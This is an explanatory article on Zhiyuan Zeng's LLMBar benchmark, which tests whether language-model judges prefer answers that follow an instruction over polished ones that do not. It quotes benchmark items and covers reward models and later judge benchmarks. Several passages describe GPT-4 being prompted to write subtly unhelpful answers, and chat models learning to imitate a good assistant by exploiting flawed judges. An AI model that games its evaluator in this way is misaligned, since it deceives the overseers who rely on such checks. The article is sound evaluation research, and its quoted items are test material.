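# Zhiyuan Zeng on whether language models can be trusted to judge instruction following

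## Who Zhiyuan Zeng is and how the LLMBar test was built in 2023

Zhiyuan Zeng is a computer scientist who works on measuring and training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. He is the first author of LLMBar, a 2023 test of whether a language model can tell an answer that follows an instruction from one that only looks better. Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, and they train new models on those grades. If a grader rewards a pleasant tone over a correct answer, the grades are misleading and the new models learn to favor tone over correctness.

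Zeng did this work as an undergraduate at Tsinghua University in China. *Lab*, the roster of Danqi Chen's research group at Princeton University, lists him as a visiting undergraduate for the summer of 2023. By February 2026, when he gave the talk *RLVE* (2026) on training models with rewards that programs check, he was a second-year PhD student at the University of Washington, advised by Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Pang Wei Koh. Several researchers share his name, and *Zhiyuan Zeng*, a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, links to four others and mixes his papers with work on antennas and industrial intrusion detection. His own papers are the ones whose affiliations or co-authors fit this career, such as LLMBar and *EvalTree*, which presents a method for finding models' weaknesses that he later developed with Wang and colleagues at Washington. All of his papers have several authors,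 so the views in them are shared.

### Why models began to grade models

In 2023, human raters were still the standard for judging responses to requests that, unlike general-knowledge benchmarks, have no answer key, such as a request for a nickname or a plan for a science project. But people are slow and expensive, and a second group of raters may not reproduce the verdicts of the first. New models were also coming out faster than anyone could organize panels to compare them. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, the paper that introduced LLMBar, describe how researchers turned to LLM evaluators instead. An LLM evaluator is a language model together with the prompt that tells it how to judge. The prompt usually shows one instruction and two outputs and asks which output is better. Changing either the model or the prompt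 makes a different evaluator.

Such verdicts can be used to train models as well as rank them. Each has the form "for this instruction, this output over that one", and developers call a large collection of them preference data. They use it to train a reward model, a second model that takes an instruction and a single output and returns a score. During further training, the chat model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback because people originally supplied the preferences. By 2023 some developers had begun using language models to supply them.

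An evaluator's mistakes can therefore put the wrong model on top in a comparison of finished models. In preference data, they can also train a reward model to give high scores to the wrong responses, which the chat model then learns to produce. Zeng and colleagues worried about progress toward models that imitate a good assistant without doing the task. Earlier research gave them reason to think this imitation would be easy, because a model can pick up an engaging tone by copying examples, while even the strongest models in 2023 still had trouble following instructions.

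### What was wrong with the earlier tests

To test an evaluator, researchers need a meta-evaluation benchmark, a set of instructions and output pairs for which someone has already decided which output is correct. Several existed when Zeng arrived at Princeton. Their makers had mostly sampled output pairs at random and asked crowd workers which output they preferred.

In many random pairs, neither output is better. In one item from AlpacaFarm, a simulation framework that comes with human preference labels, the instruction is to write one yes-or-no question. One output asks whether the reader had lunch today, and the other whether the reader attended the meeting. Both follow the instruction. AlpacaFarm's label nevertheless marks the lunch question as better, so an evaluator that picks the meeting question loses a point.

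Zeng and colleagues took low agreement between human raters as a sign that many test items recorded a rater's taste. They cite agreement of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, another widely used test, where choosing at random between two options would give 50%. An evaluator that judged instruction following perfectly would still lose points on these items, while one that happened to share the raters' liking for long answers would gain points. Using such a test to choose evaluators could therefore reward the wrong skill.

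The complaint has merit, but the percentages are a crude measure. MT-Bench includes ties, and a third option gives two raters an extra way to disagree, so a 50% baseline may make its raters look more random than they were. A company that wants people to enjoy its product also has good reason to measure taste. The low figures do support the narrower point that labels of this kind cannot show that an evaluator is good at judging anything objective.

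LLMBar tests only instruction following, which Zeng and colleagues define as reading an open-ended instruction correctly and meeting its stated requirements. They distinguish this from superficial quality, meaning the tone, length, detail or format that makes an output attractive whether or not it follows the instruction.

### What an LLMBar item contains

Each item is a tuple (I, O₁, O₂, p), where I is the instruction, O₁ and O₂ are two outputs, and p is the gold label, 1 or 2, for the output that is objectively better. An evaluator passes an item only by choosing that output, and gets no partial credit for arguing well for the other one.

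The benchmark has 419 items, with 100 in a Natural set and 319 in an Adversarial set that has four subsets. In the Adversarial subsets, O₁ is the output that follows the instruction and O₂ is the attractive one that does not.

| Set or subset | Items | Where the output that follows the instruction came from | Where the other output came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Existing preference datasets, with edits | Existing preference datasets, with edits |
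| Neighbor | 134 | A weak model, LLaMA-7B | A stored answer to a similar instruction |
| GPTInst | 92 | LLaMA-7B or a stored answer | ChatGPT, answering an instruction that GPT-4 had altered |
| GPTOut | 47 | LLaMA-7B or a stored answer | GPT-4, under orders to be subtly unhelpful |
| Manual | 46 | Construction by hand | Construction by hand |

For the Natural set, Zeng and colleagues sampled items from AlpacaFarm and from LLMEval², which pools 15 older preference datasets. They read every item and, if neither output was objectively better or the label was wrong, they fixed the item where possible and discarded it otherwise. They discarded the lunch question and an LLMEval² item in which a user asks for help hacking into someone's Facebook account and both outputs refuse in almost identical words.

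Zeng and colleagues sometimes made extensive repairs. One AlpacaFarm instruction asked for an inversion of "The trees were covered with snow." The first output negated the sentence, and the second said the snow was covered with trees. AlpacaFarm's raters had favored the second. Zeng and colleagues rewrote the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion, saw that both outputs now failed, and replaced the second with a correct one, "Covered with snow were the trees." They present the Natural set as a reflection of real-world conditions. It is closer to those conditions than the Adversarial set, but they removed pairs with no clear winner, which are common in real use.

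### The Neighbor subset and the cube

In ordinary data, polished answers tend to be correct, because a stronger model usually writes better and gets more right. An evaluator could therefore score well by judging only polish, without checking the instruction. The Adversarial set separates polish from correctness, and the method used to build Neighbor, its largest subset, is the clearest example.

The authors start with an instruction I from a dataset D. They used three datasets of instructions with answers: Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT. For each I they retrieve a second instruction I′ from the same dataset by the rule

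I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), taken over all I″ in D for which sim(I, I″) < ε.

Here sim is cosine similarity. A model named INSTRUCTOR turns each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two lists is close to 1 when the meanings are close. The rule selects the most similar instruction below the ceiling ε. Suppose ε were 0.9 and three candidates had similarities of 0.97, 0.86 and 0.30. The rule would skip the first and take the second. The first is probably a paraphrase of I, so a good answer to it would also answer I, and the item would have no wrong output. The third is about something else, so a judge could easily tell that its answer doesn't follow I.

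LLaMA-7B, a small model tuned to follow instructions, then generates O₁ by answering I. For O₂, Zeng's team uses the answer that the dataset already stores for I′, which came from a stronger writer: the OpenAI model text-davinci-003 in Alpaca, people in OpenAssistant, and ChatGPT in ShareGPT. Each pair therefore consists of a plain answer to the right question (O₁) and a well-written answer to a slightly different question (O₂).

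One item shows the whole process. The instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The retrieval rule finds a neighbor, "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" LLaMA-7B answers the original instruction with only a number, 144. The stored answer to the neighbor explains the calculation in two full sentences and ends with the general formula, 6s², but doesn't use the side length of 4.

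This candidate then went through adversarial filtering, which removes items that a chosen set of evaluators mostly gets right. The authors ran four ChatGPT-based evaluators on each candidate, showing each one the two outputs in both orders, for a total of eight labels. They discarded the candidate if more than four labels matched the expected answer, so a four-to-four tie was enough to keep it. A tie does not always mean that polish misled the evaluators. An evaluator that always picks the first output is right in one order and wrong in the other, so four such evaluators would produce a tie on every candidate.

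After the filter, Zeng and colleagues checked each surviving item by hand. One item involved the surface area of a cube with side 4. LLaMA-7B had answered 144, but the correct answer is 6 × 16 = 96. The researchers corrected the answer and kept the item, with the bare "96" as the gold choice over the polished formula.

Without that correction the benchmark would have penalized evaluators for rejecting a false answer. The order of the steps leaves a loose end, however. The eight labels for this item date from when O₁ was still 144, and an evaluator that preferred a correct formula to a wrong number had a decent case. In the procedure that Zeng and colleagues describe, manual correction comes last, so the filter's verdict applies to the item before the repair. It does not establish that ChatGPT would also have passed over "96". (The polished answer has a flaw of its own. It speaks of multiplying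 the side by itself twice, which taken literally gives the volume, before it arrives at the right formula.)

The filter also made the Adversarial set harder for ChatGPT, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. It selected items partly because ChatGPT-based evaluators failed on them, so those evaluators' low scores on the set partly reflect that selection. For any evaluator, a score on the set measures how well it judges when the more polished response follows the instruction less well, but not how often such cases occur in everyday use.

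### The other three subsets

For GPTInst, the authors asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write the altered instruction instead of retrieving one. Their prompt required that a correct response to the new instruction be as similar as possible to a correct response to the original, but still be wrong for the original. ChatGPT then answered the new instruction, and its answer became O₂. The authors also tried using ChatGPT to write the altered instructions, but it failed almost every time.

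GPT-4 mostly altered instructions by swapping a phrase. For example, it changed a question about the meaning of "smaller fish to fry" into one about "bigger fish to fry", and the wrong output in the finished item competently explains the familiar idiom instead of the one in the question. The authors found these alterations less varied than the pairs found by retrieval. Some barely changed the meaning. In one of their examples, a question about why people feel remorse over actions they see as immoral became one about why people feel guilt over behavior they believe is unethical. A good answer to either question would answer both, so only a manual check can keep such a pair from becoming an item with two right answers.

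GPTOut keeps the original instruction. Zeng and colleagues told GPT-4 to write a response that looked correct but was unhelpful in a way people would not easily notice. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously silly. When asked to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, for example, it wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. This is one reason the subset has only 47 items. Zeng and colleagues also note that a GPT-4-based evaluator may have an unfair advantage on this subset because GPT-4 wrote the text being judged, and they left the question open.

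Zeng and colleagues wrote the Manual items themselves, modeling them on the other subsets. One item is a question about what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The correct output says in one sentence that there was an independence referendum. The incorrect output is a full paragraph on Catalan culture, the regional economy and the independence movement that never mentions the vote. Another item is a request for a detailed plan for a high-school science competition. The correct output proposes a project on alternatives to plastic bottles. The other output is better formatted but incorrect because it is a plan for building a time machine, which nobody can do.

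That last item, like the cube item, shows that instruction following in LLMBar depends a good deal on factual correctness. "144" has the form that the cube instruction called for and fails only because it is false. The authors name factual correctness as a separate quality that they did not set out to test, but the items do not fully separate it from instruction following. An evaluator can fail the cube item because polish swayed it or because it cannot multiply, and the gold label does not distinguish the two failures.

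A few gold labels are debatable. One GPTOut instruction reads "Make up a nickname for me." The first output asks the user for an interesting fact to base a nickname on, and the second offers the nickname "Nickname". The gold label marks the first as better, on the grounds that nobody would accept "Nickname" as a real nickname. That is reasonable, but a strict reader could object that the user asked for a nickname and the first output doesn't supply one. The paper's case against earlier tests depends on LLMBar's labels being objective, so it matters whether people who didn't write the labels would choose the same outputs.

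### The human check

Zeng and colleagues drew 80 items at random, 20 from the Natural set and 60 from the Adversarial set. Two of the paper's authors judged each item and picked the output that better followed the instruction. Those who had curated the items took no part because they knew the gold labels. The two annotators agreed on 18 of the 20 Natural items (90%) and 57 of the 60 Adversarial items (95%), or about 94% overall, far above the 66% and 63% agreement on the older tests.

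These figures record how often two people agreed with each other, which is different from how often they were right. Two annotators who make the same mistake agree. To get from agreement to accuracy takes an assumption about how their errors relate. The simplest is that each annotator is right with the same probability a and that their errors are independent. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

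A = a² + (1 − a)², which gives a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

(The equation has a second root, in which both annotators are usually wrong.) For A = 0.95, the formula gives an accuracy of a ≈ 0.974 for each annotator, or about 97%. For the Natural set's 90%, it gives about 95%.

Those estimates are close to the best case. Whenever two annotators disagree on a two-way choice, one of them is wrong, so with 5% disagreement their average accuracy cannot exceed 97.5%. Shared errors would lower it further, and they are plausible in an adversarial benchmark, where every item has an output designed to attract the wrong choice. Counting how often the annotators matched the gold labels would have measured their accuracy directly. Zeng and colleagues instead report the agreement rate and use it as the human baseline for the accuracy of LLM evaluators. If the annotators' errors were independent, that baseline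 is a couple of points too low, and the evaluators trail people by slightly more than the paper's comparison suggests.

The sample is also small. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97% for 18 agreements in 20, and from about 86% to 98% for 57 in 60. The check therefore cannot show that people find the Adversarial items easier than the Natural ones, although the raw agreement rate is higher on the Adversarial items. The annotators were researchers on the project rather than typical raters, and they presumably shared the curators' idea of what following an instruction means. Their agreement is good evidence that people who hold that idea can apply it consistently, even to items built to mislead. It does not show whether crowd workers with no stake in the definition would have chosen the same outputs, including for "Nickname".

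## What LLMBar found about evaluators and their prompts

Zeng and colleagues ran LLMBar on evaluators that used five language models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT, Google's PaLM2, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and the open model Falcon-180B-Chat. These are 2023 models, so the results apply to judges of that generation. The sample is also small compared with *ReIFE* (2024), a later study of instruction-following evaluators that covered 25 models.

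Each evaluator judged every pair of outputs twice, with the order swapped the second time. Average accuracy is the share of these judgments that match the gold label. The positional agreement rate is the share of pairs for which the evaluator chose the same output both times. Random guessing would give about 50% on both measures.

### Scores with a plain prompt

The plain prompt, which Zeng and colleagues call Vanilla, instructs the model to select the output that is "better for the given instruction" and to name it without explanation or ties. With this prompt GPT-4 scored 93.5% on the Natural set and 73.1% on the Adversarial set. ChatGPT, which cost a thirtieth as much to run, scored 79.0% and 32.0%. (The Adversarial figures are plain averages of the four subset scores, so the 46 Manual items count for as much as the 134 Neighbor items.)

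ChatGPT's 32% is far worse than guessing, but the adversarial filter partly explains the low score. The ChatGPT evaluators used for filtering could average no more than 50% on the candidates that survived, so another ChatGPT evaluator with a similar prompt was likely to do badly too.

The score does show a consistent preference for the wrong output. An item that the evaluator gets right in one order and wrong in the other counts as half right, so the share of items it gets right in both orders is

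R = a − (1 − g) / 2,

where a is average accuracy and g is the positional agreement rate. On the Neighbor subset, ChatGPT had an accuracy of 17.9% and an agreement rate of 73.1%. That works out to 6 items right in both orders, 92 wrong in both, and 36 on which it changed its choice. Guessing would have produced about 33 items right in both orders.

Zeng's team did not use LLaMA-2 in the filtering, yet it scored 32.6% on the Adversarial set and 19.0% on Neighbor, almost the same as ChatGPT. So the weakness is not limited to the model they filtered against. LLaMA-2's scores still do not show how often it would err on unfiltered pairs, because pairs that mislead one chat model may well mislead another. PaLM2 did better, at 60.7%. Falcon scored 47.6%, but it chose the same output in both orders on only 39.7% of items, so its verdict often depended on the order of the outputs.

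### Why earlier tests made evaluators look alike

Older benchmarks had shown much smaller differences between evaluators. FairEval, for example, has 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a smaller open model. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT matched the human verdict on 53.8% of these questions and GPT-4 on 61.3%, a difference of six questions. Individual human annotators averaged 71.7%.

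Zeng and colleagues tested eight evaluators, pairing each of four models with a plain and an improved prompt, on FairEval, LLMEval² and MT-Bench. The evaluators had similar scores on each of these benchmarks, but on LLMBar's Adversarial set, GPT-4 led ChatGPT by 41 points with the plain prompt. Zeng's team concluded that LLMBar is the better benchmark for choosing an evaluator.

The filter against ChatGPT inflates that 41-point gap. The Natural set is a fairer comparison because it did not go through the filter, and GPT-4 led there by 14.5 points, still about twice its lead on FairEval. The noisy labels of the older tests are a plausible reason for the difference, but they are a weaker explanation for LLMEval², for which Zeng and colleagues listed 80% human agreement in the first version of their paper. They left that figure out of the final version.

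Newer models are also wrong more often on LLMBar than on LLMEval². Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, had five open models vote on each pair with one-letter verdicts. The majority was wrong on 37.1% of LLMBar items and 21.0% of LLMEval² items. The models were fairly small, and the LLMEval² figure comes from test samples of only 40 items, but the difference is large.

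### How the prompting strategies work

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to improve an evaluator. Zeng and colleagues compared prompting strategies from earlier work with three of their own, called Rules, Metrics and Swap.

The Rules strategy adds a short set of rules before the item. They tell the model to consider first whether an output "honestly/precisely/closely executes the instruction", and only then its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. They also state that an output should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. The last rule is to avoid bias and treat both outputs as equally likely to be better, whatever their order. All the other strategies in the main comparison also include these rules.

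With chain of thought, the model must write a brief explanation before it names a winner, because an explanation written afterward could become a defense of the choice.

Reference, which comes from the work on MT-Bench, has the model answer the instruction itself. The model then sees its own answer, labeled as the work of a strong AI assistant, beside the two outputs. For the cube item, a model that first works out 96 can check the outputs against that number.

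With Metrics, the model first writes up to three questions about what a good output for the instruction would contain. For the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4 wrote questions about whether the output gives exactly three tips, whether the tips are relevant and good for health, and whether it leaves out any extra advice. The model then judges the pair of outputs using these questions. The first and last questions apply the general rules to this instruction, which is unsurprising because the prompt for writing the questions repeats those rules.

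Swap addresses position bias. The model judges the pair in both orders, giving an explanation each time. If its verdicts conflict, it reads the explanations, presented as a debate between two assistants, and makes a final decision. In the Swap+CoT variant, it also explains that decision.

ChatEval sets up a discussion among several copies of a model. Chan and colleagues gave each copy a different role, let the copies read one another's comments in turn, and then took a majority vote. But when every copy had the same role description, discussion brought no real improvement over a single judge.

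### Where GPT-4's improvement came from

The best strategy for GPT-4 combined Rules, Metrics and Reference. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on the Adversarial set from 73.1% to 82.8%.

| Items | Plain prompt | Rules | Rules, Metrics and Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 64.2% | 78.7% | 85.4% |
| GPTInst | 76.6% | 86.4% | 89.7% |
| GPTOut | 76.6% | 77.7% | 72.3% |
| Manual | 75.0% | 80.4% | 83.7% |
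| Adversarial average | 73.1% | 80.8% | 82.8% |
| Natural | 93.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |

Rules alone accounts for 7.7 of the 9.7 points. Metrics and Reference together add the other 2.0, and adding only Reference to Rules gives nearly all of that gain, reaching 82.6%. This split depends on the order in which the strategies are added. Zeng and colleagues did not report Metrics or Reference without Rules, so either might have produced much of the same gain over the plain prompt.

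Weaker models gained less from the rules. PaLM2 rose from 60.7% to 65.2% with Rules and to 69.5% with the full combination, so only about half of its gain came from Rules. LLaMA-2 rose from 32.6% to 37.1% with Rules and to 43.4% with the combination. ChatGPT fell slightly with Rules, from 32.0% to 30.6%, but reached 38.9% with the combination. Even with the combination, ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 stayed below chance.

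On GPTOut, GPT-4 scored lower with the full combination (72.3%) than with the plain prompt (76.6%). The difference is only four verdicts out of 94, so it could be noise. If it is real, Metrics is the more likely cause, because GPT-4 scored 77.7% with Reference and 73.4% with Metrics. The wrong outputs in GPTOut address the right instruction but are unhelpful, and an evaluator using a short checklist of requirements may accept them.

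Zeng and colleagues also tried other prompts, which made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy. With one or two worked examples added to the Rules prompt, its accuracy was 79.7% and 79.5%, compared with 80.8% without them. When GPT-4 scored each output separately from 0 to 9 using the plain prompt, its accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 73.1% when it compared the outputs directly. ChatGPT was hard to use this way because it gave both outputs the same score on 41% to 54% of items, depending on the subset.

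### Why chain of thought did not help

Adding chain of thought to the Rules prompt lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the Adversarial set from 80.8% to 76.6% and PaLM2's from 65.2% to 55.1%, although many researchers expected judges to do better when they explain themselves. LLaMA-2 and the June 2023 version of ChatGPT improved slightly.

Zeng and colleagues read the explanations and found that they often favored the superficially better output even more strongly. In an extra test, for example, they put a request for an unhelpful answer before ordinary instructions, which made the unhelpful output the correct choice. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 84.7% with Rules and 29.7% with chain of thought. Its explanations often ignored the request and correctly described the other output as more helpful.

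That account does not cover everything in the scores. The last two columns below apply the formula for R to the reported Adversarial averages.

| Model | Accuracy, Rules | Accuracy, Rules and chain of thought | Right in both orders, Rules | Right in both orders, Rules and chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8% | 76.6% | 76% | 70% |
| PaLM2 | 65.2% | 55.1% | 51% | 25% |
| LLaMA-2 | 37.1% | 39.0% | 23% | 14% |
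| ChatGPT (June) | 30.6% | 33.2% | 11% | 10% |

None of the four models was right in both orders more often when it explained its choice. LLaMA-2's accuracy rose slightly because it became less consistent. Its choice changed with the order on about half the items instead of 28%, which pulls a score below 50% up toward 50%. PaLM2's agreement rate between the two orders dropped from 72.1% to 39.6%, and the share of items it got wrong in both orders fell from about 21% to 15%. That share should have risen if explaining had strengthened its preference for polished answers. Explaining seems to have hurt PaLM2 mainly by making it more sensitive to position. GPT-4 fits the paper's explanation better, since it was wrong in both orders on about 17% of items instead of 15%.

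The result also reflects the models and prompt used in 2023, when the judges were asked for a brief explanation and had not been through the later kind of training for long reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with reasoning mode on and off, and found that reasoning made them clearly more accurate on RewardBench, a test for reward models. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation made weaker judges much less consistent on hard pairs, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helps when a verdict requires checking, as in mathematics and code, and can hurt when it brings in irrelevant considerations. Zeng's team saw a similar failure in 2023.

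### Consistency without much accuracy

Swap made evaluators much more consistent. On the Adversarial set, GPT-4's positional agreement rate was 91.0% with Rules and 96.0% with Swap, but its accuracy was about the same, at 80.8% with Rules and 80.1% with Swap. Swap recovered the accuracy GPT-4 had lost with chain of thought, and most of what PaLM2 had lost, but neither model was more accurate with Swap than with Rules alone.

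The starkest example is ChatGPT, whose agreement rate was 53.0% with chain of thought and 80.1% with Swap, while its accuracy moved only from 33.2% to 33.3%. By the same arithmetic as before, the share of items it got right in both orders rose by about 14 points, and so did the share it got wrong in both. Swap resolved ChatGPT's conflicting verdicts no more accurately than a coin toss would have. A developer who used agreement between orders as a sign of quality would have been badly misled.

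ChatEval also did not beat Rules alone on average, scoring 78.9% with GPT-4. It did better than Rules on Neighbor and GPTInst but almost ten points worse on GPTOut. Chan and colleagues had found that discussion raised agreement with people on FairEval by 2.5 points for GPT-4 and 6.2 for ChatGPT. Those gains are small for a test of 80 questions, and they reflect human preference rather than instruction following.

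### Harder sets

With good prompts GPT-4 did reasonably well on LLMBar, so Zeng and colleagues built some harder sets to find where it would still fail. One has 89 items with constraints on wording that a few lines of code could check, such as using exactly 23 words or avoiding the letter "f". Each instruction puts meeting the constraint before everything else, including the quality of the response. The correct output is a weak model's plain answer that meets the constraint, and the wrong one is a better answer that does not. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, scored 46.6% with Rules and 55.6%, barely above chance, with the full combination.

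Another set uses addition in base 9. One item asks for 75 + 48. The correct output starts with 5 + 8 = 14, because thirteen is one nine and four ones, and gets 134. The wrong output is also presented as base-9 addition but adds in base 10 and gets 123. GPT-4 scored 21.3% with Rules alone, usually choosing the base-10 answer, and 93.5% with the full combination. On the same problems in base 10, its score rose from 63.9% to 94.4%.

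The jump in base 9 is the largest gain that any prompt gave GPT-4, and it is hard to explain. Reference seems the obvious cause because the model solves the problem before it judges, though many of its reference answers should have been wrong, since Zeng and colleagues picked problems that GPT-4 got wrong without worked examples. Perhaps a flawed attempt was still enough to show which output used the right method, or perhaps the generated questions directed GPT-4's attention to the base. Zeng and colleagues did not test Metrics and Reference separately here. Chain of thought, at 22.2%, had almost no effect.

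### Did the rules give away the answer?

The Rules text closely matches the standard behind LLMBar's gold labels. It puts following the instruction ahead of helpfulness and detail, and it counts extra material against an output. Many of the wrong outputs in the Adversarial set attract judges with such material. Zeng and colleagues say they drew on insights from LLMBar when they designed their prompts. A skeptic could argue that a judge with the plain prompt was applying a different idea of "better", and that most of GPT-4's improvement came from a prompt that described the labeling standard.

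This has some merit. The improved prompt made little difference on the three older benchmarks, whose labels follow no such standard, though their noise could hide a real gain. But a judge ought to know the standard, and the annotators in the human check knew it too. Their 95% agreement should therefore be compared with GPT-4's 80.8% with Rules, which leaves a gap of about 14 points even when the standard is clear. ChatGPT got slightly worse when given the rules, so knowing the standard did not enable the model to apply it.

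In the comparisons on the harder sets, both prompts contain the rules, so the rise from 21.3% to 93.5% in base 9 must come from Metrics, Reference or the two together. These strategies therefore do more than reveal the standard. The same can't be concluded about Rules, because Zeng and colleagues reported no plain-prompt scores for the harder sets. Ba and colleagues later varied the standard in a similar way, with one prompt under which an output with any material error should lose, but they used the changes to detect unstable verdicts and did not compare the accuracy of the prompts. Either way, anyone building an evaluator has reason to state the standard in the prompt. A model asked only which output is better has to choose the standard itself, and in 2023 GPT-4 scored nearly eight points lower with such a prompt.

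## What the findings mean for AI feedback, and what later tests of judges show

Zeng and colleagues also tested models that developers use to produce training signals on LLMBar. Two were reward models from AlpacaFarm, one trained on language models' preferences and the other on people's. They scored 31.1% and 38.0% on the Adversarial set. SteamSHP, a preference model that reads two outputs together and picks one, scored 31.1%. On the Natural set, the three models scored between 63.5% and 70.0%, well behind GPT-4.

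On Neighbor, the AlpacaFarm model trained on machine-made labels scored 17.9%, failing to put the correct output ahead on 110 of 134 items. The filtering may explain part of this, because Zeng and colleagues used four ChatGPT-based evaluators from AlpacaFarm and so may have kept the kinds of pairs that the model's machine labelers got wrong. The model trained on human labels scored 38.1%, which is better but still below chance.

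### How a judge's error could reach a trained model

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the standard way to train a reward model, which gives each output a score r and treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which output the labeler preferred:

P(output 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels. Suppose an LLM judge labels many pairs like the cube item, each with a plain correct output and a polished wrong one, and picks the polished output in a share q of them. If the reward model treats all these pairs alike, the best fit is

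r(polished) − r(plain) = ln(q / (1 − q)).

With q = 0.2, the difference is −1.39, so the plain output scores higher even though a fifth of the labels are wrong. With q = 0.68, ChatGPT's error rate on the Adversarial set with the plain prompt, the difference is +0.75 and the polished output scores higher. The training signal weakens as the judge's error rate on similar pairs rises, and it reverses once the judge gets more than half of them wrong. More labels from the same judge would not correct the reversal.

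A chat model trained on such scores would learn to answer the cube question with the general formula instead of "96". If the developer then uses the same judge to compare the old and new models, the judge will tend to prefer the new one, making the mistake look like an improvement.

Accurate labels only partly protect against this problem, because a reward model can fit ordinary data fairly well by learning to recognize polish. This may have happened to the AlpacaFarm model trained on human labels, though its raters may also have liked polish.

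This account is an inference from LLMBar's results. Zeng and colleagues warn of models that only imitate a good assistant, but they did not train a model on flawed judgments to test the effect. They also do not discuss the oversight of AI systems, though their results suggest a problem for it. If a person relies on one model to check another's work, the check would be most likely to fail when the work looks good but is wrong.

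How often that happens is another matter. If a share f of real pairs resembles the Adversarial set and the rest resembles the Natural set, the judge's overall error rate is

e = f × e(Adversarial) + (1 − f) × e(Natural).

For GPT-4 with the plain prompt, e is 7.5% if f is 5%, and 16.7% if f is 50%. LLMBar doesn't estimate f. It could also grow during training, because a chat model that learns from a judge that favors polished answers will produce more polished wrong answers.

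### RewardBench and its successor

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in March 2024, made LLMBar part of the routine testing of reward models. They evaluated more than 80 models. The Chat Hard category combines all 419 LLMBar items with 37 from MT-Bench and weights every item equally, so LLMBar determines 92% of the Chat Hard score. A separate Chat category has easier pairs, such as an answer from GPT-4 Turbo paired with one from a small 2023 model.

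| Model | Chat | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9% | 93.0% | 67.9% | 77.2% | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9% | 91.0% | 31.3% | 39.1% | 76.6% | 47.8% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 95.8% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 25.0% | 51.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3% | 71.0% | 83.6% | 62.0% | 46.8% | 71.7% |

ArmoRM and Starling have the same Chat score, so a developer who looked only at easy pairs would have had no reason to prefer one over the other. But they are almost 37 points apart on Neighbor. Starling was below chance on three of the four Adversarial subsets, even though it ranked fifth overall among the open models in the paper.

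The Qwen model has the opposite profile, with the highest Neighbor score in the table but a Chat score not much better than chance. A judge with a mild preference for plain answers would produce this pattern, because LLMBar's Adversarial set is designed so that the less attractive output is always correct. Lambert and colleagues did not test that explanation. Still, a high Adversarial score is good evidence of judgment only when the same model also does well on pairs where the better-looking answer is correct.

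*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. It drops LLMBar's items but uses LLMBar's method for a subset called Focus, in which a language model rewrote each prompt slightly so that answers to the rewritten prompt would be wrong for the original. The reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, which lowers the chance score to 25%. The researchers checked the method by hand but not each of the 495 Focus items, a weaker safeguard than LLMBar's item-by-item check.

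The top model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4% on Focus but 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following, a subset where prompts set constraints such as answering without the letter "u" and programs check which answers comply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.5% on Focus and 61.9% on Precise Instruction Following. By 2025, a small reward model could reliably reject answers to a slightly different question, but it often missed broken constraints. In 2023, GPT-4 also often missed these on the harder set of wording constraints that Zeng's team built.

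Malik and colleagues also examined how well benchmark scores predict results in use. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from several standard tests. The models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers, although Focus scores alone were a weaker predictor. When they trained chat models with 17 of the reward models, this correlation mostly disappeared. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chat models if they shared a base model and a prompt distribution with the chat model being trained. Some of the highest scorers did not meet that condition and gave worse results. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such tests is necessary for good training but does not guarantee it. Judge errors therefore affect trained behavior less directly than the formula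 above suggests, at least for average performance on general tests.

### Whether better prompts help other models

*ReIFE*, presented at the NAACL conference in 2025, paired 25 open models with 15 prompting methods, six of them from Zeng's team, making 375 evaluators. It tested them on LLMBar's two sets, 200 MT-Bench items, and 411 InstruSum items, whose instructions ask for a particular kind of summary of a long article. The baseline was the LLMBar paper's direct prompt with rules. The table gives averages over the 25 models.

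| Method | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 74.7% | 53.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| Rules and chain of thought | 73.6% | 53.6% | 70.2% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Rules, Metrics and Reference | 76.6% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 67.6% |
| PREPAIR | 76.4% | 61.8% | 69.7% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Aspect by aspect, in two stages | 77.1% | 42.3% | 72.5% | 62.3% | 63.6% |

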